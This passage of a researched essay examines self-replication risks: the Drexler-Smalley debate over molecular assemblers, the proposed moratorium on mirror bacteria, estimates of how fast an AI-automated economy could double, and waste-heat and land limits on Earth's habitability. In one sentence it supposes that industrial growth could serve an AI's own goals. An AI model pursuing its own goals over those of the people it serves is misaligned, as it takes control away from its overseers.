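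To control a chemical reaction, Smalley argued, an assembler must hold the atom it is adding and also manage the atoms around it. His fat-fingers objection is that there isn't room for enough fingers to do this, because the fingers are made of atoms too. His sticky-fingers objection is that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

Drexler replied in an open letter published by the Foresight Institute that his assemblers had no such fingers and didn't need them. They would hold reactive molecules in the right position and let them react by ordinary chemistry, as enzymes do, and as ribosomes do when they build proteins. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that this ruled out most of the materials Drexler wanted to make. In a June 2004 letter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote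 that he had heard of scientists who accepted Smalley's conclusions, but had found none willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water.

Drexler had the stronger argument on that last point, since chemists routinely carry out controlled reactions in dry solvents. Freitas and Merkle add that Smalley's objections concern building with positioned molecules, not self-replication, which bacteria already achieve. But answering those objections doesn't show that a working machine can be built. A ribosome makes soft chains of amino acids from parts that the cell supplies, so it offers little evidence about stiff carbon machinery that finds its own parts outdoors. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, reasonably treated ribosomes and atom-moving microscopes as signs that atomically precise manufacturing might be feasible, while accepting that it didn't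 exist and might never exist.

Recent experiments have strengthened Drexler's case a little. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Freitas and his co-author Ralph Merkle are among the paper's authors. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope scans a surface with a sharp probe whose tip is hard to see. In the inverted version, specially made molecules on the surface serve as tools, and the tip of the probe becomes the workpiece.

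The work that followed in May and June 2026 used carbon. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) concerns carbon structures on hydrogen-coated silicon. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), the company's researchers added carbon to chosen sites on a clean silicon crystal and removed silicon atoms from it, producing several previously unreported structures.

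These results count against the sticky-fingers objection in its most general form, because the tools did release their atoms. They are still very far from gray dust. Freitas's simplest replicator has 70 million atoms and would take 133 years to build at one atom a minute. The microscope also doesn't copy itself, and it needs a vacuum, a laboratory and a staff.

### Factories without wild replicators

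By 2004 Drexler thought the danger he had described in 1986 was a distraction. He and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that machines that can't copy themselves offer a simpler and more efficient way to build things with molecular precision. In their proposed factory, tiny fabricators are fixed in place, receive purified chemicals and follow outside instructions. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, wished he had told people sooner to picture such a factory as a bulky box with a fan and "small rubber feet", about as mobile as a desktop printer. He still thought physics permits runaway replication, but he saw no incentive for anyone to do the difficult engineering it would require.

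Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes with approval a list by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology that shows how difficult a free-living replicator would be to build. The replicator would need to move around, keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry its complete blueprints and a computer to read them, break down whatever it found into simple ingredients, and assemble those into a copy, all within one microscopic package. A fabricator taken out of a factory would be inert and could do none of these things.

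The list supports Freitas's view that a machine able to eat every kind of living matter wouldn't appear by accident. He made one partial exception, for an experiment that deliberately tried to evolve general-purpose artificial life. Gray dust would live on four simple gases, so it wouldn't need most of the chemistry for digesting a forest, which is probably the hardest item on the list. It would, however, need solar cells, a radiation shield and a body with almost no silicon, sulphur or metal.

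The argument from incentives is sound for manufacturers, but it covers only people who want products. The same passage that says gray goo has no military or commercial value also says that a blackmailer might find it useful, as might an irresponsible hobbyist of the sort who writes computer viruses. As Freitas puts it, showing that free-ranging replicators are undesirable and unnecessary doesn't show that nobody will build one. An expanding civilisation might also want machines that gather their own materials, because no supplier would exist where they were going.

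### Why bacteria haven't done it

The fastest bacteria can copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes, quicker than gray dust would, but in most soil and seawater they are usually short of something they need to grow that fast. Freitas gives the example of the open ocean, where a shortage of iron limits the growth of plankton even though light and carbon are plentiful.

Other organisms limit the growth of natural replicators. Microscopic algae at sea contain about a billion tonnes of carbon and fix around 50 billion tonnes a year, so they replace themselves roughly once a week. Their total mass hardly changes, because animals eat them and viruses burst them about as fast as they multiply. A replicator that doubled weekly without such losses would increase a thousandfold in ten weeks.

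The history of life suggests that the biosphere cannot safely absorb everything that copies itself. About 2.4 billion years ago, after bacteria had begun to split water for photosynthesis, their waste oxygen accumulated in the air. Oxygen was poisonous to much of the life that existed then, and it permanently changed the chemistry of the Earth's whole surface. The change took many millions of years, but it happened because these bacteria could live on water, air and light, and nothing stopped them from spreading.

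Photosynthesis stores about 0.1 per cent of the sunlight that Earth absorbs each year (at 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon), partly because plants run short of water, nitrogen, phosphorus or iron. Gray dust would need no phosphorus or iron and would take nitrogen from the air, so it wouldn't face the shortages that limit plankton.

### Mirror bacteria

The most serious current warning about a new replicator comes from biology. In December 2024, a group of scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, and supported the warning with a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their field.

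Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems, viruses and digestive enzymes help keep natural microbes in check, but they recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to attack a mirror cell.

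The handedness that protects a mirror bacterium would also limit its food. Most of the biosphere would have the wrong handedness for it, so it could use fewer nutrients than an ordinary microbe. Unlike the machine that eats everything, it couldn't convert a forest into copies of itself in a few days, and nobody in the debate claims that it could. The worry is that it would infect plants and animals that couldn't defend themselves, and spread through soil and water at the expense of natural microbes. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, described it to the *Financial Times* as an invasive species that might disrupt ecosystems across the planet, and called the threat potentially existential, according to Euro2day's *Βακτήρια-καθρέφτες απειλούν να εξαφανίσουν τη ζωή στη Γη*.

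No experiment has tested any of this on a whole mirror bacterium, because none exists. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that, according to British government science advisers, reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but might also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect cells. The article also says it is too strong to claim that mirror bacteria would certainly destroy all life on Earth, which seems right. Calculation alone can't settle how far such a bacterium could spread on a restricted diet, and releasing one to find out would be indefensible.

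Estimates of the time available also vary. The 2024 warning estimated that the capability was at least a decade away and would need large investment. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a later strategy, cites experts who expect that it could arrive within the next few decades. Even the longer estimate deserves attention, because biologists already know from ordinary cells that the mirror version's basic design works, while nanotechnology researchers are still placing atoms on a crystal.

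The strategy comes from the research organisation RAND, which published *Mirror Life* in July 2026. *Mirror Life* argues that the usual approach of watching a technology and managing its harms can't work here, because containment may become impossible once one viable organism exists. It predicts few reliable warning signs before that point. It therefore recommends that the United States seek agreement with other scientific powers, especially China, and rely on openness, because the materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy.

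In July 2026 the White House published rules against dangerous pathogen research. The creation of mirror organisms appears in a footnote to the list of prohibited work, according to the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The rules apply to federally funded research. Institutions that break them can lose that funding and go without new federal life-science grants for five years, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Extending them to privately funded work would require a new law from Congress. At the time of that report, no government had passed a law banning mirror life, and scientists disagreed about whether to do so yet.

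Some opponents of mirror life don't usually favour prohibitions. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall have defended risky experiments on viruses for years, to the annoyance of Wain-Hobson. Wain-Hobson concedes in *More tedium to call out* that in June 2026 the pair applied their own test of risks and benefits to mirror organisms and concluded that nobody should make them. They would still allow work on individual mirror molecules, which can't multiply and may serve as longer-lasting drugs.

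So far the researchers' voluntary halt has held. It resembles the relinquishment Joy asked for in 2000, though it covers a single kind of organism and began before anyone had made one. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the success to five conditions: the scientists agreed that the harm could not be contained, their community was small, its pioneers were willing to give up their projects, the work had no commercial funding, and no state had tied its standing to making the organism first. The last two could change without any new discovery in biology.

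## Factories that build more factories: how fast an automated economy could grow

An economy could multiply without nanomachines or any new biology. Steel mills, power stations and machine shops already make almost everything needed to build more of them. But they can't make workers, so a country that built a second set of factories today couldn't staff it. If AI and robots could do all the work, industry could manufacture its own workforce too, and the whole national economy would become a replicator. Writers on AI call very fast growth of this kind an industrial explosion.

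No single machine in an automated economy has to copy itself or work outdoors, so most of the objections to gray dust don't apply. The economy would also start from a large base, since human-made things already weigh about as much as all living things do without their water. If energy use doubled twelve or thirteen times, it would match the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

### From human hands to nanotechnology

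Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They expect physical growth to start later than growth in AI ability and to be slower. A developer can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it is trained, but even with a perfect robot design, manufacturers would need years to produce millions of robots.

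In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers might wear cameras and microphones while an AI advises them in real time and reorganises the factory around them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. They also estimate that people who lose office jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplied together and rounded, these gains give about ten times today's physical output.

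A tenfold increase looks more like an upper limit than a central estimate. The factors overlap, since the best firms produce more partly because they employ better workers. A bricklayer who works twice as fast also needs twice as many bricks. Tenfold output would take nearly ten times the ore, energy and transport, and the estimate leaves out the time needed to build the extra mines and power stations.

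In the second stage, robots replace human workers and factories begin to build more factories on their own. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time from data on American manufacturing. In 2022, manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made only buildings and equipment, they would have doubled their stock in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

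Davidson and Hadshar give less weight to their other estimate, which starts from a robot that costs $100,000. Working day and night at twice the average pace, it could do the work of six labourers earning $40,000 each and pay for itself in five months. But the additional robots would also need new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about one year because AI would replace expensive human planning. Their main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years". Thirteen doublings would take 13 years at one year each and 39 years at three.

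They expect growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. In most industries they looked at, costs halve after output doubles between one and five times, and they assume that halving the cost of robots would double the growth rate. They also estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight striking Earth could run 10^14 humanoid robots at 100 watts each, or two robots for every three square metres of land. Reaching that number from the 100,000 or so built by 2025 would take 30 doublings. By then, on their middle estimate, the number of robots would double every few hours.

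This extrapolation soon breaks down if we take it literally. Suppose growth starts at one doubling a year and speeds up twofold after every three doublings. All 30 doublings then take six years, and the last nine fit into about 15 days. During those 15 days the robots' power demand would rise from all the energy humanity now uses to 500 times as much. However steeply robot costs fall, power stations could not be built that fast. Davidson and Hadshar partly anticipate this problem, warning that any other equipment whose cost falls more slowly could hold back the whole expansion.

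For the third stage, nanotechnology, they therefore rely on biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so replicators with brains can multiply that quickly. They treat days or weeks as the limit on how fast robots could double. But flies and rats eat matter that other organisms have already assembled, whereas an economy has to start from ore and sunlight. Duckweed, a floating plant that lives on light, air and dissolved minerals, can double in about two days, so growth that fast is possible from simple inputs. Whether anyone could build a machine that grows from such inputs, has a brain and can make use of steel is as uncertain as the rest of nanotechnology.

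### What an input-output table measures

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has made a much more detailed estimate of the second stage. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he works out how fast American industry, as it operated in 2017, could reproduce itself if AI could do all human work at a competitive cost and no other technology improved.

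His data come from input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Each column lists the inputs to one industry's output. The aluminium column, for example, records how many dollars' worth of electricity, ore and machining went into each dollar's worth of metal. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. The most detailed American table covers 402 industries, most recently for 2017. In 1945, Leontief used an early version to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points.

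The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth that such recipes allow. Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), applies the method. If nobody consumes anything, each industry's output has only three uses, and the accounts must balance:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is a list of every industry's yearly output. Ax is what industries use up in production, such as the coal that goes into steel. Dx replaces worn-out equipment. K is the equipment needed per dollar of yearly output, so gKx is the new equipment needed for every industry to grow at rate g. A theorem about tables with no negative entries guarantees that only one value of g lets every industry produce something, and this is the fastest rate the economy can sustain. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by g.

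### An economy with two industries

As a small example, suppose an economy has only machine factories and power stations, both made of machines. To make $1 worth of machines a year, a factory needs $0.75 worth of installed machines and uses $0.25 worth of power. To supply $1 worth of power a year, a power station needs $3 worth of installed machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Factories that make $100 of machines a year therefore need $75 of machines and $25 of power. The power stations need another $75 of machines, which brings the total to $150. Of the $100 built each year, $15 replaces worn-out machines and $85 is growth. The rate g is 85/150, or 0.57 a year, so the economy doubles every 1.2 years. Moving machines from the factories to the power stations would only produce power nobody could use, and moving them the other way would leave the factories short of power.

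Now suppose the same $150 of machines mainly supplies households, as in the last column.

| Dollars' worth | Fastest-growing economy | Economy that serves households |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in factories | 75 | 15 |
| Machines in power stations | 75 | 135 |
| Power to households each year | 0 | 40 |
| New machines each year | 100 | 20 |
| Machines worn out each year | 15 | 15 |
| Net growth each year | 85 (57%) | 5 (3%) |

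Both economies have the same technology and wealth, but one grows 17 times as fast as the other. If the slower economy keeps supplying its households with $40 of power a year and puts everything else into growth, its stock of machines takes 5.1 years to double. The second doubling takes 1.9 years and the third 1.5, and later doublings approach 1.2 years. The maximum growth rate is therefore a poor estimate of growth in the first few years.

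### Binder's results

Binder estimates from the American tables that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* breaks this estimate into steps. The table below converts his growth rates into doubling times, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Doubling time at present operating levels | Doubling time if plants run round the clock |
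|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 months | 11 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 16 months | 12 months |
| New equipment waits 1 month and new buildings 6 months before use | 18 months | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months |

The fourth row supports the claim that the economy would double in well under two years even with construction delays. If buildings took two years to complete and equipment took six months, plants running around the clock would still double in about 18 months, excluding the extra mining costs.

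Binder also writes that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That figure seems to leave out construction delays, because halving the growth rate behind the second row, for plants that run round the clock, gives about 21 months. His longer calculation, which includes the delays and higher mining costs, gives 26 months. He claims that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference, but in his series it raises the doubling time for round-the-clock plants from 11 months to 18. Neither point changes the order of magnitude of the doubling time.

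American production methods suit a country where labour is expensive, so a robot economy would probably abandon many of them. In the third part of the series, Binder removes offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments, allows cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and lets industries return to older methods with more workers and fewer machines. These changes shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. He also finds that the rate at which American industry could copy itself with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because firms replaced workers with machinery.

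He takes construction delays more seriously at these speeds. In his simplest model, a stock of machines that would grow at rate r without delays grows instead at the rate g that solves g = r × e^(−gL), where L is the delay. With a six-month delay, an r of 1.5 a year gives a g of 0.94, and doubling r to 3 raises g only to 1.45. Improving the machines therefore adds less and less to growth unless construction also speeds up.

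### The slow first years

The United States today resembles the household economy in the example. To match Binder's fastest-growing economy, it would have to raise machinery from 1.1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from 5 per cent to almost 20. In the second part of his series, Binder works out the quickest way to make this change without reducing anyone's current consumption.

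He uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. Energy production can't double in the first two years after full automation, even if people reinvest everything they can. With realistic construction delays and saving rates, the first doubling takes four or five years. In one typical case, it takes 4.3 years and the second doubling takes 2.3. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

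A slow start adds several years to the simple calculation. If the first two doublings of energy take 6.6 years and each later one takes 14 months, human energy use takes nearly 20 years to reach the level of absorbed sunlight. If each later doubling takes 26 months, it takes about 30 years. Both periods are very short for a planet, but long enough for people to notice and debate the change. The calculation also assumes that the recipes keep working at thousands of times today's scale, which nobody has shown.

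### Energy and ore

Oil is the first important resource to run short. Binder estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust it. Coal would last much longer, but he rules out burning it on that scale because of the climate. At costs projected for 2030, and not counting construction delays, an economy running on solar panels and batteries would double in about 18 months, and one running on nuclear power in about 17. At today's costs, he puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one. His solar case includes only four hours of storage, which wouldn't power a factory through a winter night, so the 18-month estimate is probably too short for industry that must run overnight.

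The energy needed to make solar panels also limits growth. If a panel takes T years to produce as much energy as went into making it, then a field of panels whose entire output goes into making new ones can grow at a rate of at most 1/T. T is roughly a year for present panels, so the field couldn't double in less than about eight months. Including the energy needed to build the panel factories raises T to perhaps a year and a half, and the shortest doubling time to about 13 months.

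Engineers could lower this limit a good deal. Much of a panel's glass and metal protects it outdoors for 25 years, but an economy that doubles every year has little use for panels that last that long. Much thinner panels that lasted a single year might take only days to generate the energy used to make them. However, nobody makes such panels in bulk, and they wouldn't speed up growth much if machine tools or chip factories then became the slowest part to copy.

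Metals matter less at first because mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Binder expects that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, which would barely slow growth. But these estimates cover an economy perhaps ten times the present size, and one that used as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight would be 6,000 times the present size. It would have to rely mainly on common elements such as iron, aluminium and silicon, and use different machines from those in the 2017 tables.

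### Automating the last tasks

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control robots, since remote work already includes planning, spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, so he considers control harder to supply than the hardware. The argument holds for a machine that already has human-level control, but it doesn't establish when one will exist. Binder says that current AI systems aren't close to being able to do all human work.

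He answers the objection that some tasks might resist automation by arguing that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes that a former truck driver could do the remaining work, which might be servicing a chip factory. Even if he is right, a twentyfold increase is only a little over four doublings. Energy use could grow 6,000-fold with the present workforce only if no more than one task in 6,000 still needed people, or if people became much faster at the remaining work. Even a small share of tasks that resisted automation could therefore limit growth enough to save the biosphere, at least until someone automated them.

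Binder expects somebody to do so within those first four doublings. That seems likely if AI keeps improving, but it is the only part of his calculation that relies on new technology.

### Permits, appetites and economists

Regulation can delay construction or forbid it. The faster estimates in the third part of Binder's series include no time for permits, and no current government comes close to that. A year or two of paperwork would lengthen each doubling without stopping growth. Refusing a permit has a much larger effect, because robots can't build on land their owners aren't allowed to use. Binder replies that the work would move to a more permissive country, but that depends on whether competition outweighs restraint.

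Demand is another limit. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting any new things people might come to want. A tenfold increase is between three and four doublings, so most of the thirteen doublings needed to match Earth's sunlight would have to serve some purpose other than the comforts people want today, such as an arms race, much larger ambitions or an AI's own goals.

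Most economists expect far less growth. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 1 per cent to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that this estimate essentially assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities. He concludes that forecasts of slow growth amount to forecasts that full automation won't happen, which he regards as a claim about technology rather than economics. He allows that they may be right.

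Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, gives the textbook argument that doubling every input should double output, because people can set up identical copies of existing factories. If factories can also make labour, nothing in that argument keeps growth slow. Growth in physical output would affect living things, but GDP may not capture it. As machines become cheap, people may spend most of their money on things that stay scarce, such as a human teacher or a house by the sea, so measured GDP could rise modestly while steel production doubled every year.

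In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether economic growth could become about ten times as fast as now. That would be roughly 30 per cent a year, or a doubling every two and a half years. They reviewed nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. Growth of 30 per cent a year is well below Binder's maximum but close to his estimates for an economy that also produces goods for people to consume.

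The person who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Input-output tables can't show how likely it is, because they contain no information about when robots will be able to carry out the production processes in the tables or what the robots' owners will choose to make.

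### How fast robots multiply now

The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9 per cent in 2025 to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, the stock doubles every eight years. The federation expects yearly installations to rise from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029, so it isn't forecasting explosive growth before then.

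Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from a very small base. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one count of more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Another firm counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry group claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. According to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, Bank of America expects 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, which would mean doubling about every 13 months.

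Few of these machines are used in manufacturing. The federation counted about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, and its secretary general said many went to research institutions or companies collecting data to train AI. Carmakers were testing single robots or tens of them. In the third quarter of 2026, most of the growth in shipments came from theme parks, shops and other public places, and factory and warehouse use was still at the trial stage, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

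None of this contradicts Binder, whose calculation starts only once machines can do all the work. A fast rise in robot shipments isn't evidence for him either, because people still build the robots, and smartphone numbers once grew just as quickly even though smartphones don't copy themselves. A fall in the human labour needed to make robots, chips and power stations would be better evidence. *Explosive growth from substitution* compares such a change to the Industrial Revolution, when new technology freed production from its dependence on land. It calls labour's share of the AI supply chain the most uncertain number in the question, and says nobody has yet seriously tried to measure it.

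## Waste heat and land: how industrial growth could make Earth uninhabitable

A fully automated economy could end life on Earth through its waste heat alone, even if it used no living thing as material or fuel. The heat balance that Freitas applied to replicators also applies to steelworks and data centres. The more heat they release, the warmer Earth must become to radiate it away.

In the 1960s, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated that waste heat from human activity would rival the heat from the Sun in less than two hundred years at the growth rate of the time (Balbi and Lingam, *Waste Heat and Habitability*, 2024). Reaching that level so soon would require energy use to grow by about 5 per cent a year. Energy use has about tripled since 1969, whereas 5 per cent growth would have multiplied it by about 15.

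### From 20 terawatts to a lethal climate

Present energy use of about 20 TW comes to 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. Human greenhouse gas emissions trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat has little effect on today's climate. Six doublings would raise energy use to 1,280 TW, or 2.5 watts per square metre, which is about 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. If waste heat has the same effect per watt, six doublings of energy use would eventually cause about 1.9°C of warming (1.6 to 2.5°C), on top of any warming from greenhouse gases.

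The published models of waste heat give less warming. For the same 2.5 watts, the formula that Balbi and Lingam use gives about 0.75°C, and the one in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, by Hein and Rudelle (2020), gives 0.8 to 1.1°C. Both formulas leave out the extra warming from water vapour and melting ice, so their results are too low by a factor of about two, but this shifts their dates by only about one doubling time.

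Hein and Rudelle assume that economic growth would have to end at 7°C of warming, when heat and humidity in some regions would stop people from cooling themselves by sweating. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, use a later limit, the runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans evaporate. In the climate models they cite, this starts when Earth absorbs 10 to a little over 20 per cent more heat than it does now. The table shows how much growth would lead to each limit.

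| Point reached | Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Years at 2% annual growth | Years if use doubles every two years | Years if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of absorbed sunlight (about 2°C) | 64 times | 6 | 210 | 12 | 6 |
| 7°C of warming | 240 times | 8 | 280 | 16 | 8 |
| Start of a runaway greenhouse | 600 to 1,300 times | 9 to 10 | 320 to 360 | 18 to 21 | 9 to 10 |
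| Equal to absorbed sunlight | 6,000 times | 12.5 | 440 | 25 | 12.5 |

Yearly doubling is close to the fastest growth that Binder calculated for an automated economy using existing methods.

Seven degrees of warming would be catastrophic for people but probably wouldn't end the biosphere. About 50 million years ago, Earth was at least 10°C warmer than in recent centuries, and forests grew near the poles. But living things had far longer to adjust then, and forests can't migrate in eight years. Hein and Rudelle cite an estimate that 6°C of warming might kill about 90 per cent of species.

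The oceans would delay the warming by about two years if energy use doubled every year and the heat mixed evenly through the top 70 metres of the sea. At any moment, the surface would show only about a quarter of the warming that the current heat output would eventually cause. But if energy use stopped growing once warming reached 2°C, and every machine kept running, warming would eventually reach 8 or 9°C. Shutting machines down would help fairly quickly, because waste heat, unlike carbon dioxide, doesn't build up in the air.

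Some places would overheat long before Earth as a whole did. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* cites forecasts that waste heat will warm the surface by 0.4 to 0.9°C on a continental scale by 2100. If industry released 1,280 TW over 1% of Earth's surface, that area would give off about 250 watts per square metre, slightly more than the sunlight Earth absorbs per square metre on average.

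### Which energy sources add heat

The table assumes that all the energy is additional to the sunlight Earth absorbs. Fission and fusion add energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. Satellites that beam power to the ground also add energy, because most of the sunlight they collect would have missed the planet. Coal and gas add heat too, but their carbon dioxide causes far more warming.

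Wind turbines and solar panels on the ground mostly redirect energy that Earth already absorbs. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, by Zhu and Zhu (2026), calls them thermodynamically safe, and Hein and Rudelle count no extra heat from them. That is nearly right for wind but less so for solar, because, as Balbi and Lingam point out, a solar panel is darker than much of the ground it might cover.

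Pale desert reflects about 35 per cent of sunlight, while a solar panel might reflect 10 per cent and turn 20 per cent into electricity. Such a panel would therefore add about 1.25 joules of heat to the desert for every joule of electricity, compared with about three for a nuclear power station. A forest reflects hardly more light than a panel does, so replacing it with panels adds almost no heat directly. Some of the sites where panels would warm the planet least are therefore among those where they would destroy the most life.

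### Land and light

Farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres, more than a third of all ice-free land. People already take an estimated share of about a quarter to a third of all plant growth on land. An economy ten times as large couldn't take ten times as much, because that would be more than twice the total. Most of the economic growth would have to come from machines, which need land to generate power rather than to grow food.

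The physicist Thomas Murphy calculated on his blog, Do the Math, that solar panels with 20 per cent efficiency covering all the world's land would supply about 7,000 TW. At that rate, meeting present energy use would take 0.3 per cent of the land, a tenfold larger economy would take 3 per cent, and a hundredfold larger one 29 per cent. Real solar farms leave gaps between the panels, so they might need twice as much land.

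Three per cent of the land is about the area of the European Union and would fit into half of the Sahara. An economy ten times as large could therefore run on sunlight without clearing any forest for panels. Panels on 29 per cent of the land would cover 43 million square kilometres, almost as much as all farms and pastures, while the driest deserts cover only about 25 million. The rest of the panels would have to replace crops, grassland or forest, or float on the sea and shade the plankton. Towns and roads occupy about 1 per cent of the land, so a hundred times as many, built at the same density, would fill all of it.

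If a hundredfold economy ran on fusion instead, it would use 2,000 TW and warm the planet by about 3°C. Solar panels would cover all the land after eight and a half doublings, about when heat from fusion would reach the 7°C limit. So the choice between fusion and solar power matters a great deal at a hundred times today's energy use, but it makes little difference to how long wild land plants could survive if growth continued.

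People could protect land by refusing to build on it. Hein and Rudelle use an estimate that renewable sources could supply between 200,000 and 1 million terawatt-hours a year while leaving land for other uses. That is an average of 23 to 114 TW, and the upper figure is about six times what people use now.

### Why the published dates differ

Estimates of when waste heat would end growth range from 26 years to never. In *Limits to economic growth*, Murphy calculated that if energy use kept growing tenfold each century, Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He called this an illustration of absurdity, not a prediction. The economist Wim Naudé repeated the calculation in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026) and added a case in which artificial superintelligence speeds up growth.

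The last column below replaces each paper's limit with a 600-fold increase in energy use, the earliest start of a runaway greenhouse.

| Model | Yearly growth in energy use | Limit | Published time | Time to a 600-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naudé, with superintelligence | 31.5% | 100°C at the surface | 26 or 30 years | 20 years |
| Murphy | 2.3% | 100°C at the surface | just over 400 years | 280 years |
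| Abbot and Malani, past growth continues | 2.3% | Runaway greenhouse | about 300 years | 280 years |
| Hein and Rudelle, new energy sources | 1.3% | 7°C of warming | 378 to 447 years | 480 years |
| Balbi and Lingam | 1% | Loss of habitable conditions | up to about 1,000 years | 640 years |
| Abbot and Malani, constant population | 0.53% | Runaway greenhouse | 1,500 to 2,000 years | 1,200 years |

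With the same limit in every case, the longest time is still 60 times the shortest, because the highest growth rate is 60 times the lowest. The differences between the papers' own limits affect the times much less, because the highest limit is only about six doublings above the lowest. Naudé gives about 414 years for growth of 2.3 per cent and uses the same limit in his superintelligence case, so the growth rate explains the whole difference between his two dates.

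Naudé assumes that superintelligence makes the economy grow by 35 per cent a year and that energy use grows nine-tenths as fast, or 31.5 per cent a year. In the final step he divides by 35 per cent instead of 31.5, which produces the 26 years in his abstract. The correct result is 30 years, which he also gives. The nine-tenths figure is doubtful too, because he calls it a correlation, and a correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, not how much one grows when the other does.

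He is also wrong that the oceans would boil by then. After thirty years, industry would be releasing heat fast enough to eventually bring the surface to 100°C and keep it there, but the total released by that date would be only about 4 per cent of the heat needed to bring the oceans to the boil. People would die much earlier, as he acknowledges. At his growth rate, energy use would pass the 7°C level after about 17 years.

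Abbot and Malani reach the most hopeful results. They find that between 1965 and 2020, population grew by 1.54 per cent a year, income per person by 1.73 per cent and output per unit of energy by 1.2 per cent, so energy use grew by 2.07 per cent a year. If population stopped growing and the other two trends continued, energy use would grow by only 0.53 per cent a year. (Their formula then gives 1,300 to 1,400 years, slightly less than they report.) If growth in income per person also slowed to 1.2 per cent, energy use wouldn't grow.

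In their second model, progress depends on how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate, which is measured by a number, β. Growth never reaches the heat limit if β is 0.9, but reaches it in under 200 years if β is 1.1. If β is 2.5, the median across industries in the research they rely on, growth reaches the limit in under 100 years. Growth lasting for millennia is therefore a possible result of the model, but not its central forecast.

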